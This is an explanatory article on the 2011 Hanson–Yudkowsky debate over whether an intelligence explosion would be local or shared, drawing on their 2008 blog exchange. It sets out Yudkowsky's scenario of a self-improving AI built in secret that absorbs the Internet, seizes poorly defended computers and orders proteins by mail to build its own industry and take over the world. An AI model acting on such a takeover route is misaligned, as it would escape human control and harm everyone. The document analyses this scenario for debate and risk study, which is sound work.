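# The 2011 Hanson–Yudkowsky debate at Jane Street on the intelligence explosion

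## The event, the question put to the vote, and the 2008 exchange behind it

On 29 June 2011 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the future of machine intelligence before a private audience at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. Both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, but they disagreed about who would then hold power. Yudkowsky expected one small project to pull so far ahead that it could take control of nearly everything. Hanson thought this possible but very unlikely, and expected the gains to spread over many firms and countries. They had already argued the matter at great length in writing in 2008, and they took it up again for ninety minutes at Jane Street.

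Hanson teaches economics at George Mason University. He had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, and he did early work on prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). According to Mindplex's *An extropian festival*, he started out as an evangelist for superintelligence and then changed his mind radically. His 2025 book is titled *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but in 2011 he still hoped to build a superintelligence himself, and said so on stage.

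### The terms of the argument

The idea under debate goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. He reasoned that if people could build a machine smarter than themselves, it would also be better than they are at designing machines. It would then design a still smarter machine, which would do the same in turn. Good called this an intelligence explosion. Recursive self-improvement drives it, meaning that a system improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. People have never quite managed this. They invent better tools and methods, but, as Yudkowsky argued in 2008, their brains stay the same. Hanson and Yudkowsky used the informal word "foom", which is a sound and not an acronym, for a very fast explosion inside one AI or one project.

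An explosion is local if it happens inside one project that outruns everyone else, and global if many projects share or copy each other's improvements, so that the whole world speeds up together. A global explosion can also be fast. Hanson thought that economic growth might well become much faster, and he told one questioner that the debate was about "how local that rate of change might start". First movers are the people, groups or regions that have a new technology before others do. The share of the later world they end up holding is a rough measure of how local a change was.

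Programmers might create a thinking machine by writing its code by hand or by whole-brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model of a particular scanned human brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain would. Hanson considered emulation more likely.

A reference class is the set of past cases used to predict a new one. Hanson compared an intelligence explosion with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, which he counts as the three great growth transitions. After each, the world's capacity grew much faster. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were poor guides and looked instead to the origin of life and the origin of human minds.

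### The exchange on Overcoming Bias

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where they argued briefly about the intelligence explosion in June and in earnest in November and December. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints fifty-five posts, three of them by the guests Carl Shulman and James Miller. Hanson opened the autumn round with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, mostly in secret, until its costs are so low that it can dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team did use its tools to make better tools, but it never came close to displacing anybody. Hanson asked why, if an investor ought to doubt UberTool, anyone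 should believe the same story about an AI.

On 18 November, in a post called "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk. It would more likely than not appear within a century, though progress so far gave little reason to expect it in the next few decades. Long historical trends offered only a weak hint about the future, and someone should be working on how to make such machines friendly. They differed modestly over the route, with Hanson expecting emulation first, in about two to six decades, and Yudkowsky expecting hand-coded AI. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and wrote that Yudkowsky "seems to put it as over 10%".

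The higher figure, "over 10%", is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky did not dispute it in the reply that the ebook prints under the post, where he objected only to being credited with an idea that was I. J. Good's. The figure also sets no upper limit. At Jane Street Yudkowsky spoke of "very strong reason" to expect a localized explosion, which suggests that his own estimate was well above 10%.

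Their disagreement over the numbers rested on a disagreement over evidence. Hanson relied on concepts that economists had tested against real growth for decades, and complained that Yudkowsky's account of how minds and evolution search for good designs had not been tested in this way. Yudkowsky answered that economists had experience only with human beings, and that their models didn't cover the mind's inner workings or what would happen if somebody redesigned it. By December Hanson had decided that their main disagreement was about locality, and he traced it to how much architecture matters relative to content. Architecture here means the few general design features that determine how well a mind learns and thinks, and content means the many particular facts, skills and routines it holds. He understood Yudkowsky to be predicting a takeover within weeks, but Yudkowsky replied that his argument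 would hold equally well if the rise took two years.

They also argued a good deal about safety. Yudkowsky wanted what he called Friendly AI, with values guaranteed to survive a billion successive changes to its own code. Hanson warned that many people would see a plan to build a world-dominating AI as an act of war, even if its makers meant it to be kind. Neither persuaded the other, and on 8 December Yudkowsky wrote that he felt burned by the conversation and doubted they would finish it.

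### The evening at Jane Street

Two and a half years later, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again, this time in person. By then Yudkowsky had moved to his own blog, Less Wrong. The moderator began with a vote, in which people wrote their names and positions on yellow sheets, and told them to keep a coloured sheet for a second vote afterwards. Yudkowsky and then Hanson spoke for about five minutes each. Yudkowsky spent most of his time separating Good's idea from other meanings of "singularity". He described the scenario he had in mind, "a brain in a box in a basement", only near the end. In it, a small team privately builds an AI that can reprogram itself. Hanson replied that, in the history of innovation, isolated inventors do not get ahead of the rest of the world.

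They then questioned each other freely, with many interruptions. Just after the fortieth minute of the recording, Hanson wondered aloud whether they had lost the audience, and from then on audience members steered much of the discussion. More than a dozen spoke. One patiently questioned both men until they agreed that, if all other speeds stay the same, a faster jump from below human ability to above it makes a local explosion more likely. The moderator collected the second ballots during the questions, so the closing statements, which lasted a few minutes each, could not affect the vote.

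### What the audience voted on

Nobody on stage had the exact wording of the motion. Yudkowsky said he had forgotten it and offered a loose version, asking whether "a very small nucleus" would control all the resources or a large part of civilization would take part. Hanson recalled a tighter version, in which first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate "a larger fraction of the future world" than first movers in the industrial and farming revolutions had. Yudkowsky remembered it the same way. Four days later, Hanson's *Debating Yudkowsky* gave a stronger wording, in which the first movers would "quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world".

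The word "much" makes a difference. Hanson estimated on stage that the farming revolution had ended in a roughly even split between the first farmers, as they spread, and the neighbours who copied them. If the first movers in an intelligence explosion ended up with 60% of the world, that might well make the motion true under the wording used on stage, even though "first movers" could mean a whole region and the rest of humanity would still hold 40%. A listener could therefore vote for the motion and still think the basement scenario a fantasy. Under the blog's wording, 60% would probably fall short, but neither man said what share would be enough.

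The moderator's explanation fell somewhere between the two, since he told people that a vote in favour meant expecting "a large lead" over the first movers of the earlier revolutions. Readers had the same trouble afterwards. In the Less Wrong discussion *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, one commenter cited Google and Facebook to call the thesis pretty obviously true, and thought only the meaning of "much larger" was left to dispute. Another objected that neither company had been founded at the beginning of a singularity.

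In either wording, the motion is much narrower than the 2008 posts. It assumes an intelligence explosion, so nobody had to vote on whether or when one would come. It applies to emulations as well as hand-coded AI. It also fixes the reference class as farming and industry, leaving out the arrival of humans. That omission helped Yudkowsky, because early humans displaced their rivals so completely that no later first mover could do much better. He put the choice to the audience in his own terms, asking whether the next big thing would look more like the rise of human intelligence or the Industrial Revolution.

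The debate barely touched on the design of safe AI. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky listed how bad all this might look from a human point of view among the issues "we did not get into at all", and added that even a global explosion would leave behind the people whose biological brains nobody could upgrade. The 2008 exchange had linked safe design to the question of how an AI might grow strong. As Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's fear, if a single AI could grow strong while needing little from anyone else, only its values would stop it from treating people as raw material. The vote at Jane Street concerned the first half of that argument, whether a single AI could grow strong in this way.

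### The count

| | For (Yudkowsky) | Against (Hanson) | Total | Share for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 45 | 40 | 85 | 52.9% |
| After | 32 | 33 | 65 | 49.2% |

The moderator, who called the tally "highly unscientific", declared the "against" side the winner because it had lost seven votes and the "for" side thirteen. He attributed the twenty lost votes to a large rise in undecided people, though some voters may have left or failed to hand in a sheet.

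The moderator read out only the totals, which don't show who changed sides. Perhaps thirteen supporters and seven opponents of the motion became undecided and nobody crossed over. But ten opponents could also have gone over to Yudkowsky and three supporters to Hanson, while another twenty supporters became undecided. The final count would still be 32 to 33, but Yudkowsky would have converted more than three times as many people as Hanson, the winner. If the second ballots carried names like the first, an organiser could have found out what happened by matching each person's two votes.

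Hanson wrote that he had "won" (his quotation marks) in the sense of gaining more votes, although his count fell from 40 to 33 and only his share rose. He had also "won" an earlier debate with his fellow economist Bryan Caplan, in which his side went from 10 votes against 42 to 20 against 25. He thought that winning both probably showed little about him, because "contrarians usually 'win' such debates". He did start behind in the room at Jane Street, but calling himself a contrarian is hard to square with his claim on stage that most senior AI researchers shared his view of the basement scenario. Less Wrong commenters were also unimpressed by the result. One pointed out that the margin had moved by six votes while twenty voters dropped out. Another thought the main effect of the evening was the rise in undecided people, and guessed that many listeners had heard the other side's arguments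 for the first time.

### Recordings, transcripts and the ebook

Hanson's post linked to a crude audio recording and, by 14 July, to a better video; a copy later went up on YouTube. In the LessWrong discussion, one listener found Hanson a much more effective speaker and wondered whether this was because he tended to summarize Yudkowsky's last argument before answering it. Another commenter, who had not listened to much of the recording, noted that Hanson was also much louder, probably because of where the microphone stood. Sources disagree on the date of the debate. LessWrong's wiki page gives "Wednesday June 30", but 30 June was a Thursday. The ebook gives 29 June, which fits Hanson's recollection of a Wednesday.

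For some time, readers who preferred text had only part of the debate. In *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Chris Hallquist typed out long stretches of Yudkowsky's remarks for an article he was writing, because he thought they made a good, concise statement of Yudkowsky's position. He left out Hanson's side and invited others to add it. An error in his version makes Yudkowsky appear to contradict himself. Yudkowsky seems to say that the brain probably involves a thousand deep mathematical insights, and then, a few sentences later, that the number still to find is about ten and definitely not a thousand. In the full transcript that Hanson and Yudkowsky print, the earlier sentence begins "What we can't say", which removes the contradiction.

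MIRI published that full transcript in September 2013 as part of the free ebook. MIRI's announcement, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate is now available as an eBook!* (2013), lists the transcript alongside the original posts, a summary of the dispute by Kaj Sotala, and a new technical report by Yudkowsky, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The book also contains two posts in which Hanson restated his case, one from the week of the debate and one from February 2013. A blogger at Econlib (2013) directed readers to page 431, where the transcript starts. He sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence came at all, but was surprised that Hanson so readily granted that it might.

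## Yudkowsky's case for a local explosion, and how it had changed since 2008

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky needed to show that somebody could build a mind far more capable than a human one, and that a single small project would do it alone. He tried to keep these claims separate, and complained that Hanson switched between denying that anyone could build such a mind and saying that many groups would get there together. Most of Yudkowsky's arguments on stage concerned how much more capable than a human such a mind could be. He used the basement scenario to illustrate how one group might build it.

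### The brain in the box

The scenario begins with programmers like those already trying in 2011 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can handle any mental task. The team finds a few deep insights into how intelligence works and combines them with other researchers' published work, but publishes nothing itself. Yudkowsky told the audience that the Singularity Institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs. When a listener asked whether the team would really stay silent until it had something that could take over the world, Yudkowsky replied that they "were not planning to have any windows in the basement".

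The team then builds an AI that can reprogram itself. It need not resemble a brain, which Yudkowsky called "a completely crap design", and at first it might be far faster than a person at arithmetic but slower at science. It can experiment on its own ways of thinking, keep whatever works, and buy or steal more computing power. Nobody can rewrite a human brain, so rival researchers who learned the team's insights could not use them to think better, but they could use them to build their own AI. The scenario therefore works only if the first AI improves faster than rivals can discover and copy it.

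Hanson objected that a new machine in a basement would know hardly anything. Yudkowsky answered that it would download what it needed from the Internet and absorb it very quickly. In "Hard Takeoff", a December 2008 post, he had treated the Internet mainly as a supply of poorly defended computers for an AI to take over. By 2011 he was treating it mainly as a source of knowledge, although he mentioned both uses in both years. An AI can learn this way only if it already understands what it reads, so its builders must solve general understanding first.

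### Proteins by post

An AI without hands also needs a way to act on the physical world. Yudkowsky suggested that it might learn to predict how proteins fold into the shapes that largely determine what they do. It could then email a DNA sequence to one of the commercial laboratories that already made proteins to order, and receive the proteins within seventy-two hours. The AI would use them to build molecular machines and eventually its own industry.

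One listener objected that mines and factories take a long time to build, however fast their owner thinks. Yudkowsky replied with a story about two aliens watching the Earth just after human intelligence appeared. One of them thinks people are harmless because their brains can't control ribosomes, the molecular machines that make proteins inside cells. Their intelligence doesn't let them grow new limbs, make honey or spit venom. But people bypassed ribosomes by building factories, in far less time than natural selection had taken to produce ribosomes. An AI might bypass human factories in the same way.

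The story works well against anyone who assumes that an AI must use the industry people have built. It supports the timing less well, because human industry developed quickly by the standards of evolution but still took intelligent people tens of thousands of years. The seventy-two hours allow for a single delivery and no failed designs. Yudkowsky took such delays more seriously in his 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He granted that faster thinking would do little for particle physicists waiting for an accelerator. But most laboratories close at night so that the researchers can sleep, and he inferred from this that human thinking limits progress in most fields. He still allowed that slow instruments might hold back an explosion.

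None of this was new in 2011. The mail-order proteins, with the same turnaround time, appear in Yudkowsky's post "Recursive Self-Improvement" of 1 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. Hanson remarked the next day that taking over the world might require more than a few mail-order proteins. When Yudkowsky replied that ribosomes are fairly general factories and can copy themselves, Hanson said he was only pointing out how extremely intelligent this week-old box would have to be. At Jane Street, Hanson did not challenge the proteins. He agreed that a box with as much mental capacity as the rest of civilization would be dangerous, and asked how it would get that capacity.

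### About ten insights

A basement team can't make thousands of discoveries by itself, but if only a handful are missing, it might well be the only team to make the last few. Yudkowsky guessed that researchers needed "about ten more insights", definitely more than one and fewer than a thousand, and probably fewer than a hundred.

His first argument was based on the size of the human genome, which is about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of which he took to be junk. The remaining thirty thousand or so genes have to specify the whole body as well as the brain. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with the Windows Vista operating system, though it uses its complexity much better. He reached the figure of ten by taking one insight into causality, from a book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, as his unit, then looking through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and estimating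 how many more insights of that size were missing. He admitted this was one of his more intuitive claims.

The genome is weak evidence for such a small number of insights. Even if nine-tenths of it is junk, the remaining 75 megabytes could easily hold a thousand deep ideas. A reader of Hallquist's transcript made the same point, saying that one megabyte containing a thousand insights would be much harder to understand than a vast parts list containing ten. Other readers disagreed about how much of the DNA is junk, and one pointed out that DNA needs a living cell to produce a brain. The genome also contains none of the language or skills an adult has learned. Hanson thought those mattered a great deal, and told the traders that people in firms like theirs were useful because they had learned particular jobs. Yudkowsky replied that the firm had needed very smart people before it could teach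 them anything.

The number he gave also varied during the evening. He later said that a project might need only "one or two" architectural insights to outcompete the world, and later still he imagined his own side holding five while industry published another ten. These figures can be reconciled, since a team needs all the insights to build the machine but only the unpublished ones give it a lead. He had already written in "What I Think, If Not Why", of 11 December 2008, that intelligence is mostly architecture and that architecture is mostly deep insights, but he gave no number and added that he hadn't yet said much about this on the blog.

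### The chimpanzee gap

Yudkowsky's best evidence that a small change to a brain can have enormous effects was the difference between chimpanzees and people. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and brain scans show almost exactly the same areas, some larger in people. Yet chimpanzees contribute nothing to science. He mentioned Kanzi, a famous bonobo who, as a baby, picked up what researchers were trying to teach his mother, but who still did not become a scientist.

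Yudkowsky argued that 90% of a human brain does not make 90% of a scientist, just as dialling 90% of a telephone number correctly does not reach the person. Hanson had just agreed that brain emulation would work like this, because an almost correct emulation does nothing useful, but he was more sceptical that chimpanzees and people differed in the same way.

Yudkowsky was much more confident about this evidence at Jane Street than he had been in 2008. In "Hard Takeoff" he said the gap between humans and chimpanzees only lightly suggested a threshold in intelligence, because the two lines had been separate long enough for "a good deal of complex adaptation". At Jane Street he called the evidence "really strong" and said that the same five million years had left no time for "any major changes to brain architecture". He mentioned no discovery that would explain his greater confidence. He had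 not always been so cautious in 2008, however. In another exchange with Hanson that year, he stressed how similar the two brains are and said that nobody could explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France.

In his follow-up post, *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson listed six reasons he understood Yudkowsky to have given for expecting powerful architectural insights, and answered each. One of the two about chimpanzees was that humans had completely dominated them. Hanson replied that culture was enough to explain this. Language let people pass on what they learned more precisely, and their free hands and wider ranges gave them more use for that knowledge. He argued that culture brings little benefit until there is enough to support it, so a modest difference could have carried humans over a threshold. Chimpanzees could not copy humans or complement them, so they gained nothing from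 human progress.

Hanson replied to the claim that chimpanzees can't work as scientists by saying that people with low IQs can't do so at the top level either, and that there is no reason to think those people lack a special piece of architecture. He said chimpanzees seem clever enough for simpler jobs but, like most animals, won't take orders. On stage he described a chimpanzee that works well for a couple of hours and then smashes everything some time the next week. Yudkowsky asked whether a tame chimpanzee would make a good scientist, and Hanson said that laboratories have plenty of roles that don't require much intelligence.

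Domestication explains why chimpanzees don't have jobs, but not why Kanzi, a bonobo who learned willingly, never came close to doing science. Culture is a much better reply. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) also attributes the compounding of human innovation to culture that accumulates over generations. But some change in the brain presumably had to make language possible, and *A Theory of Intelligences* (2023) draws on the hypothesis that brains and culture evolved together. Hanson granted that something had changed in humans, but he wanted to know how many more changes like it there could be.

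In 2013 Yudkowsky considered the objection that, if humans' great gain came from learning to share knowledge, perhaps a species can make that gain only once. He replied that humans may be only 1% of the way over the threshold, since they can't copy a skill from one head to another or make a thousand Einsteins, whereas AIs could do both. His reply gives a good reason to expect large gains, but it does little to show that one project would get them. AIs in different firms could also copy skills from each other if their owners let them, which is close to the future Hanson expected.

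### Minds that add up badly

Yudkowsky also thought that separate brains combine poorly. He told the audience that six billion humans are not six billion times as smart as one, and that hiring twice as many researchers produces twice as many papers but not twice as much progress. A human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. He blamed the limits of communication, since words carry so little compared with the connections inside one brain. An AI that made itself larger would not have to communicate its thoughts in speech. He had also used the four chimpanzees in 2008, when he added that if separate brains worked better, evolution would have given people four chimpanzee heads that argued with each other.

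Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, agrees that limited communication is one of the basic constraints on human minds. But he traces the human capacity for cumulative culture to such limits, which is much closer to Hanson's view. The chimpanzee example shows that one better brain can beat several worse ones, but the AI in the basement has to beat billions of people who specialize, trade, write things down and have their own computers.

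### A laptop against a brain

Yudkowsky gave speed as a more concrete advantage. He picked up a laptop and said that it ran at about two billion hertz, or cycles per second, while his brain ran at about two hundred. He imagined a laptop doing the same sort of thing as a brain, but a million times faster. It would do a year's thinking in thirty-one seconds, and all the thinking since Socrates in about eight hours.

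The figure for the year is right, but the figure for the time since Socrates is too low. Socrates died in 399 BC, about 2,400 years before the debate, which would take about 21 hours at that speed, not eight. The two clock rates also differ by a factor of ten million, not one million.

| Speed-up | One year of thought takes | 2,400 years of thought take | A 72-hour delivery feels like |
|---|---|---|---|
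| 1 million | 31.6 seconds | 21 hours | 8,200 years |
| 10 million | 3.2 seconds | 2.1 hours | 82,000 years |

The corrections hardly affect his point, since 21 hours is still less than a day. The bigger problem is that he compares a clock cycle with a nerve impulse, and the two involve very different amounts of work. In one cycle a processor core might add or multiply a few numbers. A neuron combines signals from thousands of others before it fires, and billions of neurons work at the same time. Clock rate measures only how quickly a chip can take simple steps in sequence, while the speed of thought also depends on how many steps a thought needs and how many the machine can take at once. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists signalling frequency as one of many constraints on the brain, along with cell count, energy and memory.

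In 2008 Yudkowsky said he suspected that most of the brain's parallelism merely makes up for slow neurons, and that a well-designed program could think much faster on a medium-sized cluster of computers. When a listener at Jane Street asked what would happen if an artificial brain ran at a billionth of human speed, he conceded that the first emulation might run a thousand times slower than a person or a thousand times faster. By 2013 he no longer expected hardware speed to be a key factor once an explosion had begun, and observed that the dominant species is not the one with the fastest neurons. A commenter in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* had wondered whether 2,500 years of chimpanzee thought, packed into eight hours, would produce anything interesting or dangerous.

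Hanson's simpler answer was that everybody has fast computers in their basements. In his post he ruled out silicon and self-modifiable code as reasons for one team to win, because every competing AI team has them. This is a strong reply if several teams have working AIs at about the same time. But Yudkowsky expected one team to get a mind working while the others had nothing comparable, in which case the speed of ordinary hardware would widen its lead.

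### Hanson's other four replies

One of the remaining reasons on Hanson's list was that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which psychologists summarize as a general factor of intelligence. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that intelligence is one thing rather than many. He guessed that Jane Street would slip down the rankings if it hired people with IQs thirty points lower. Hanson replied that the correlation could have more ordinary causes, such as people who are clever in different ways marrying each other, or brains differing in some overall chemical resource. Yudkowsky's own account of biology supports Hanson here, because he had told the audience that all healthy people have the same complex machinery in their brains. Differences in IQ therefore can't show what a new architecture would add. Yudkowsky himself called the general factor "pretty weak evidence".

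Yudkowsky relied more on failures of human reasoning. His example was the Wason selection task, in which people must decide which cards to turn over to test a rule, such as that even numbers always have vowels on their backs. The right choices are the even numbers and the consonants, but most people get it wrong. Hanson replied that any mind must trade accuracy against speed and resource use, and that such biases may do little harm in ordinary decisions. He agreed that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable, but he did not count that as a new architectural insight. In 2008, Yudkowsky had said that correcting obvious flaws could speed up scientific thinking at least a thousandfold, and Hanson had answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

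Yudkowsky also used science as an example, because it was a single trick that worked in both chemistry and biology and produced knowledge much faster than before. Hanson answered that people had probably tried similar things many times, and that science took off only when enough of them were communicating with one another. Science is also an awkward model for a local explosion because it required no change to anyone's brain, and anyone who learned the method could use it.

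The last reason was that AGI researchers concentrate on architecture and share little content. Yudkowsky had compared their projects to separate species, which can't exchange genes. Hanson pointed out that AGI researchers were a small community, and that the vast majority of AI researchers collected and implemented small insights. He added that academics have little incentive to build large systems out of many people's work, because small changes to a large project are hard to publish. The habits of AGI researchers in 2011 were therefore poor evidence about what would eventually succeed.

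### The arguments that receded

In 2008 Yudkowsky had put much more weight on feedback. "Recursive Self-Improvement" uses the example of a bond that pays interest. If the owner spends the interest each year, the total received grows linearly, *y* = *m*·*t*. If the owner reinvests it, growth is proportional to the amount already there, d*y*/d*t* = *m*·*y*, which gives compound interest, *y* = e^(*mt*). More generally, he replaced *y* = f(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = f(*y*). Natural selection had improved brains from outside at a fairly steady rate, and those brains, without changing much, had produced roughly exponential growth in technology. An AI that redesigned itself would feed its output back into the mind doing the work. Yudkowsky expected this process to either fizzle out or run away, because steady growth would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate.

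The outcome depends on f. If growth is proportional to *y*, then *y* grows exponentially. If it is proportional to the square root of *y*, growth is slower than exponential, and if it is proportional to *y* squared, *y* becomes infinite in a finite time. Yudkowsky did not claim to know the function, and warned that nobody could use such equations to describe a real AI. Hanson replied that in real economies dozens of factors speed each other up, and the combined growth is still usually exponential. The equation also doesn't show whether an explosion would be local, the question at Jane Street, because *y* could stand for the abilities of one project or of the whole world. Yudkowsky needed a separate reason for thinking the loop would stay inside one project, and in both 2008 and 2011 he gave the same one, that people can't rewrite their own brains.

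He had also argued in 2008 that a takeover within a week was not as strange as it sounds. A processor running at 2 GHz takes about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Yudkowsky called the range between them a narrow window, and thought that an explosion, if it happened at all, would probably be fast by human standards. These counts measure how much calculation fits into a given time, but not how much an AI would need or how long it would wait for experiments. Hanson was unmoved by the large numbers. When Yudkowsky pointed out that a week is 10⁴⁹ Planck intervals (a tiny natural unit of time in physics), Hanson compared himself to the woman in the Monty Python sketch who gives up her liver after hearing how vast the universe is.

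At Jane Street, Yudkowsky used no equations and did not repeat the comparison of a week with a century. He introduced Good's feedback loop at the start and compared it to a nuclear pile going critical at the end, but he spent far more time on chimpanzees and missing insights. He had not abandoned the older argument, and in 2013 he returned to feedback at length, again predicting that a self-improving mind would either stall or break through. By then he no longer insisted that the project would be in a basement, and suggested that it might belong to a hedge fund, a university, Google or a government.

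## Hanson's case for shared growth, and how it had changed since 2008

Before making his case, Hanson conceded that machines would come to do most of the thinking, that growth might speed up, and that Yudkowsky might be right about the basement scenario. He also said that somebody ought to work on that possibility and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. One listener asked whether the owner of a time machine that could fetch a room-sized object from a thousand years in the future could take over the world with it. Hanson had no doubt that they could. He answered "Probably" when Yudkowsky held up his phone and asked whether something that small would be enough.

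Hanson disputed only the odds that one small group would get such a machine before anyone else had anything close. In 2008 he had put them below 1%. On stage he gave no number and called the scenario possible but not very likely. He also feared that people were neglecting other disruptive futures because this one "looks so sexy".

### Three transitions

Hanson began with history. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he estimated that the human population grew from about 10,000 to 4 million during two million years of hunting and gathering, so it doubled about every 250,000 years. Farming and then industry each made growth far faster. Econlib (2008) quoted his forecast that another such transition would speed up growth by 60 to 250 times. The figures for the past fit together well, since 250,000 years divided by 250 and then by 60 is about 17 years, close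 to his estimate that the present economy doubles about every 15 years.

He then predicted an economy that doubles every week to every month. But dividing 15 years by 60 gives about three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. A doubling time of one week would need a jump of nearly 800 times, much larger than either earlier jump.

Hanson also drew a second pattern from the same history, that the first movers seemed to gain less each time, and this was the pattern that mattered for the vote.

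| Transition | Years ago | Doubling time afterwards | What first movers gained, according to Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 2 million | 250,000 years | They displaced all their rivals |
| Farming | 10,000 | About 1,000 years (implied) | Roughly half, with neighbours who copied them making up the rest |
| Industry | 200 | 15 years | Less than a 2.5-fold rise in their share of descendants |

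The last figure comes from *History of Transition Inequality*, a post Hanson wrote for Overcoming Bias in June 2008. He thought it unlikely that more than half of the people alive today descend from the Western Europeans of 1500.

Hanson attributed the decline mainly to copying and trade. The rivals of early humans could neither copy them nor trade with them, but hunters could take up farming and intermarry with farmers. Edinburgh gained something from industrializing early, but it needed to buy from, sell to and build with the rest of northern Europe.

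In another June 2008 post, *Outside View of Singularity*, he added a reason based on human generations. If the first movers' lead always lasts for the same fraction of a doubling time, modern leaders have much less time to outbreed everyone else, because a quarter of a million years contains about ten thousand generations and 15 years contains less than one. This may help to explain the past, but it is a poor guide to software, which can copy itself many times in a month.

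Counting descendants also makes the gains from industry look more evenly shared than they were. Hanson acknowledged in 2008 that Europeans had gained more in GDP than in population, and in the debate he said that northern Europe "did more like take over the world". The motion was about who would control or dominate the new world, and a small population can control much of it. Measured by control, it is much less clear that industry's first movers gained less than the first farmers.

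### A city or a car

To support his view that minds improve piece by piece, Hanson also argued that a mind's power comes mostly from its content, and that a machine with little content starts far behind, however cleverly it is designed. He told the audience that about 70% of the world's income goes to creatures with brains. He thought it an open question how much of this they earn by being good thinkers in general and how much by knowing particular things.

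Hanson compared a mind to New York City. The city's roads, subways and pipes may well be in the wrong places, but he predicted that few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert. He first used the comparison in February 2010, in a parody that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. In it, some "super-duper smarties" discover a mathematical theory of cities, make trillions from it and spend the money on a war machine. Hanson's serious point was that nobody deeply understands why New York works, and that most of its value comes from getting a lot of details right.

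Yudkowsky replied that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a particular design and function. People can explain how a car moves without looking for a "mysterious forwardness" spread all over it. Hanson thought the word "intelligence" was closer to "betterness", a name for a vast range of things people value.

The city analogy explains why people stay put better than it explains how minds learn. People live in New York largely because other people do, and a developer can't copy millions of residents into the desert, whereas an AI developer can copy files. If a better-designed mind can also understand those files, it acquires much of the old content at once, so Hanson has to show that the most useful content is hard to transfer. The car analogy doesn't settle the matter in Yudkowsky's favor either. Hanson pointed out that the first inventors of cars could ignore filling stations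 and repair shops, but later manufacturers had to fit in with a whole industry.

### Eurisko and Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky had one real program to argue about, Douglas Lenat's Eurisko from the 1980s, which could modify itself. Both men admired it. It improved for a while and then stalled. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and Hanson agreed. Lenat then began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand until the system could read and learn for itself.

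Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that Lenat was still trying fifteen years later, and that Cyc did not seem to work even as well as Eurisko. He said Lenat had expected some chance of a foom, "and it totally didn't". Hanson answered that Cyc was impressive, but that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough. Fifteen years was an underestimate, since Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had described the project in a paper published in 1993, eighteen years before the debate.

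Their 2008 argument about Cyc was harsher and deeper. Yudkowsky proposed replacing every English name inside a program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would have almost nothing left, so he considered its knowledge fake. Hanson objected that people would also fail this test, because nobody could hold a conversation if a random symbol replaced each word.

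In 2008 Hanson expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's knowledge, if knowing a lot was anywhere near as important as Lenat believed. By July 2011 he was more cautious, and wrote that Lenat might have collected too little content or the wrong content, or put it in the wrong format. Any of these could be true, but together they make Lenat's theory hard to refute, because any failure can be attributed to a lack of the right content. Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had stalled because it lacked the abstract knowledge that lets people search for ideas efficiently, and its failure fits his explanation as well as Lenat's.

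### Five reasons to expect few great insights

In "Debating Yudkowsky" Hanson also gave five reasons for thinking that powerful architectural insights are rare. The first was that, according to research on innovation, most of its value comes from many small improvements. Ideas that help with a wide range of tasks are rarer, and usually need many smaller ideas to support them. Since intelligence covers nearly every mental task, he argued, an idea that improved all of it at once would be very rare. On stage he gave the example of locomotives, which became faster and more efficient in many small steps. Yudkowsky also expected a superintelligence to progress in small steps, but only after some very large initial insights.

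Hanson's next reason was that the human transition did not immediately raise the number of people the world could support. Like farming and industry, it only made that number grow faster. He inferred that all three worked by helping innovations spread, and that any improvement in the human brain must have mainly done the same. This argument is looser, because a brain that is better at learning from others may also be better at working things out alone.

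The other three came from AI itself. Older researchers told Hanson that new architectures were nearly always old ones rearranged. Lenat had learned from Eurisko that content was the main obstacle. And most successes had come when cheaper hardware let people apply old methods more vigorously, or when they combined many small contributions. Hanson's examples were Watson, the IBM program that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February, and the AI researcher Peter Norvig's argument for relying on large amounts of data rather than elegant theories of language.

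These are reasonable grounds for expecting the next few years of AI to resemble the last few. They are weaker evidence about general AI, since nobody had yet built it. Yudkowsky joked that senior people in AI had often become senior "by having failed to build it for the longest period of time". Hanson cited a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional society, which had found an intelligence explosion implausible. Yudkowsky said he could name researchers on his side too and would like to see a poll.

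### Leaks and secrets

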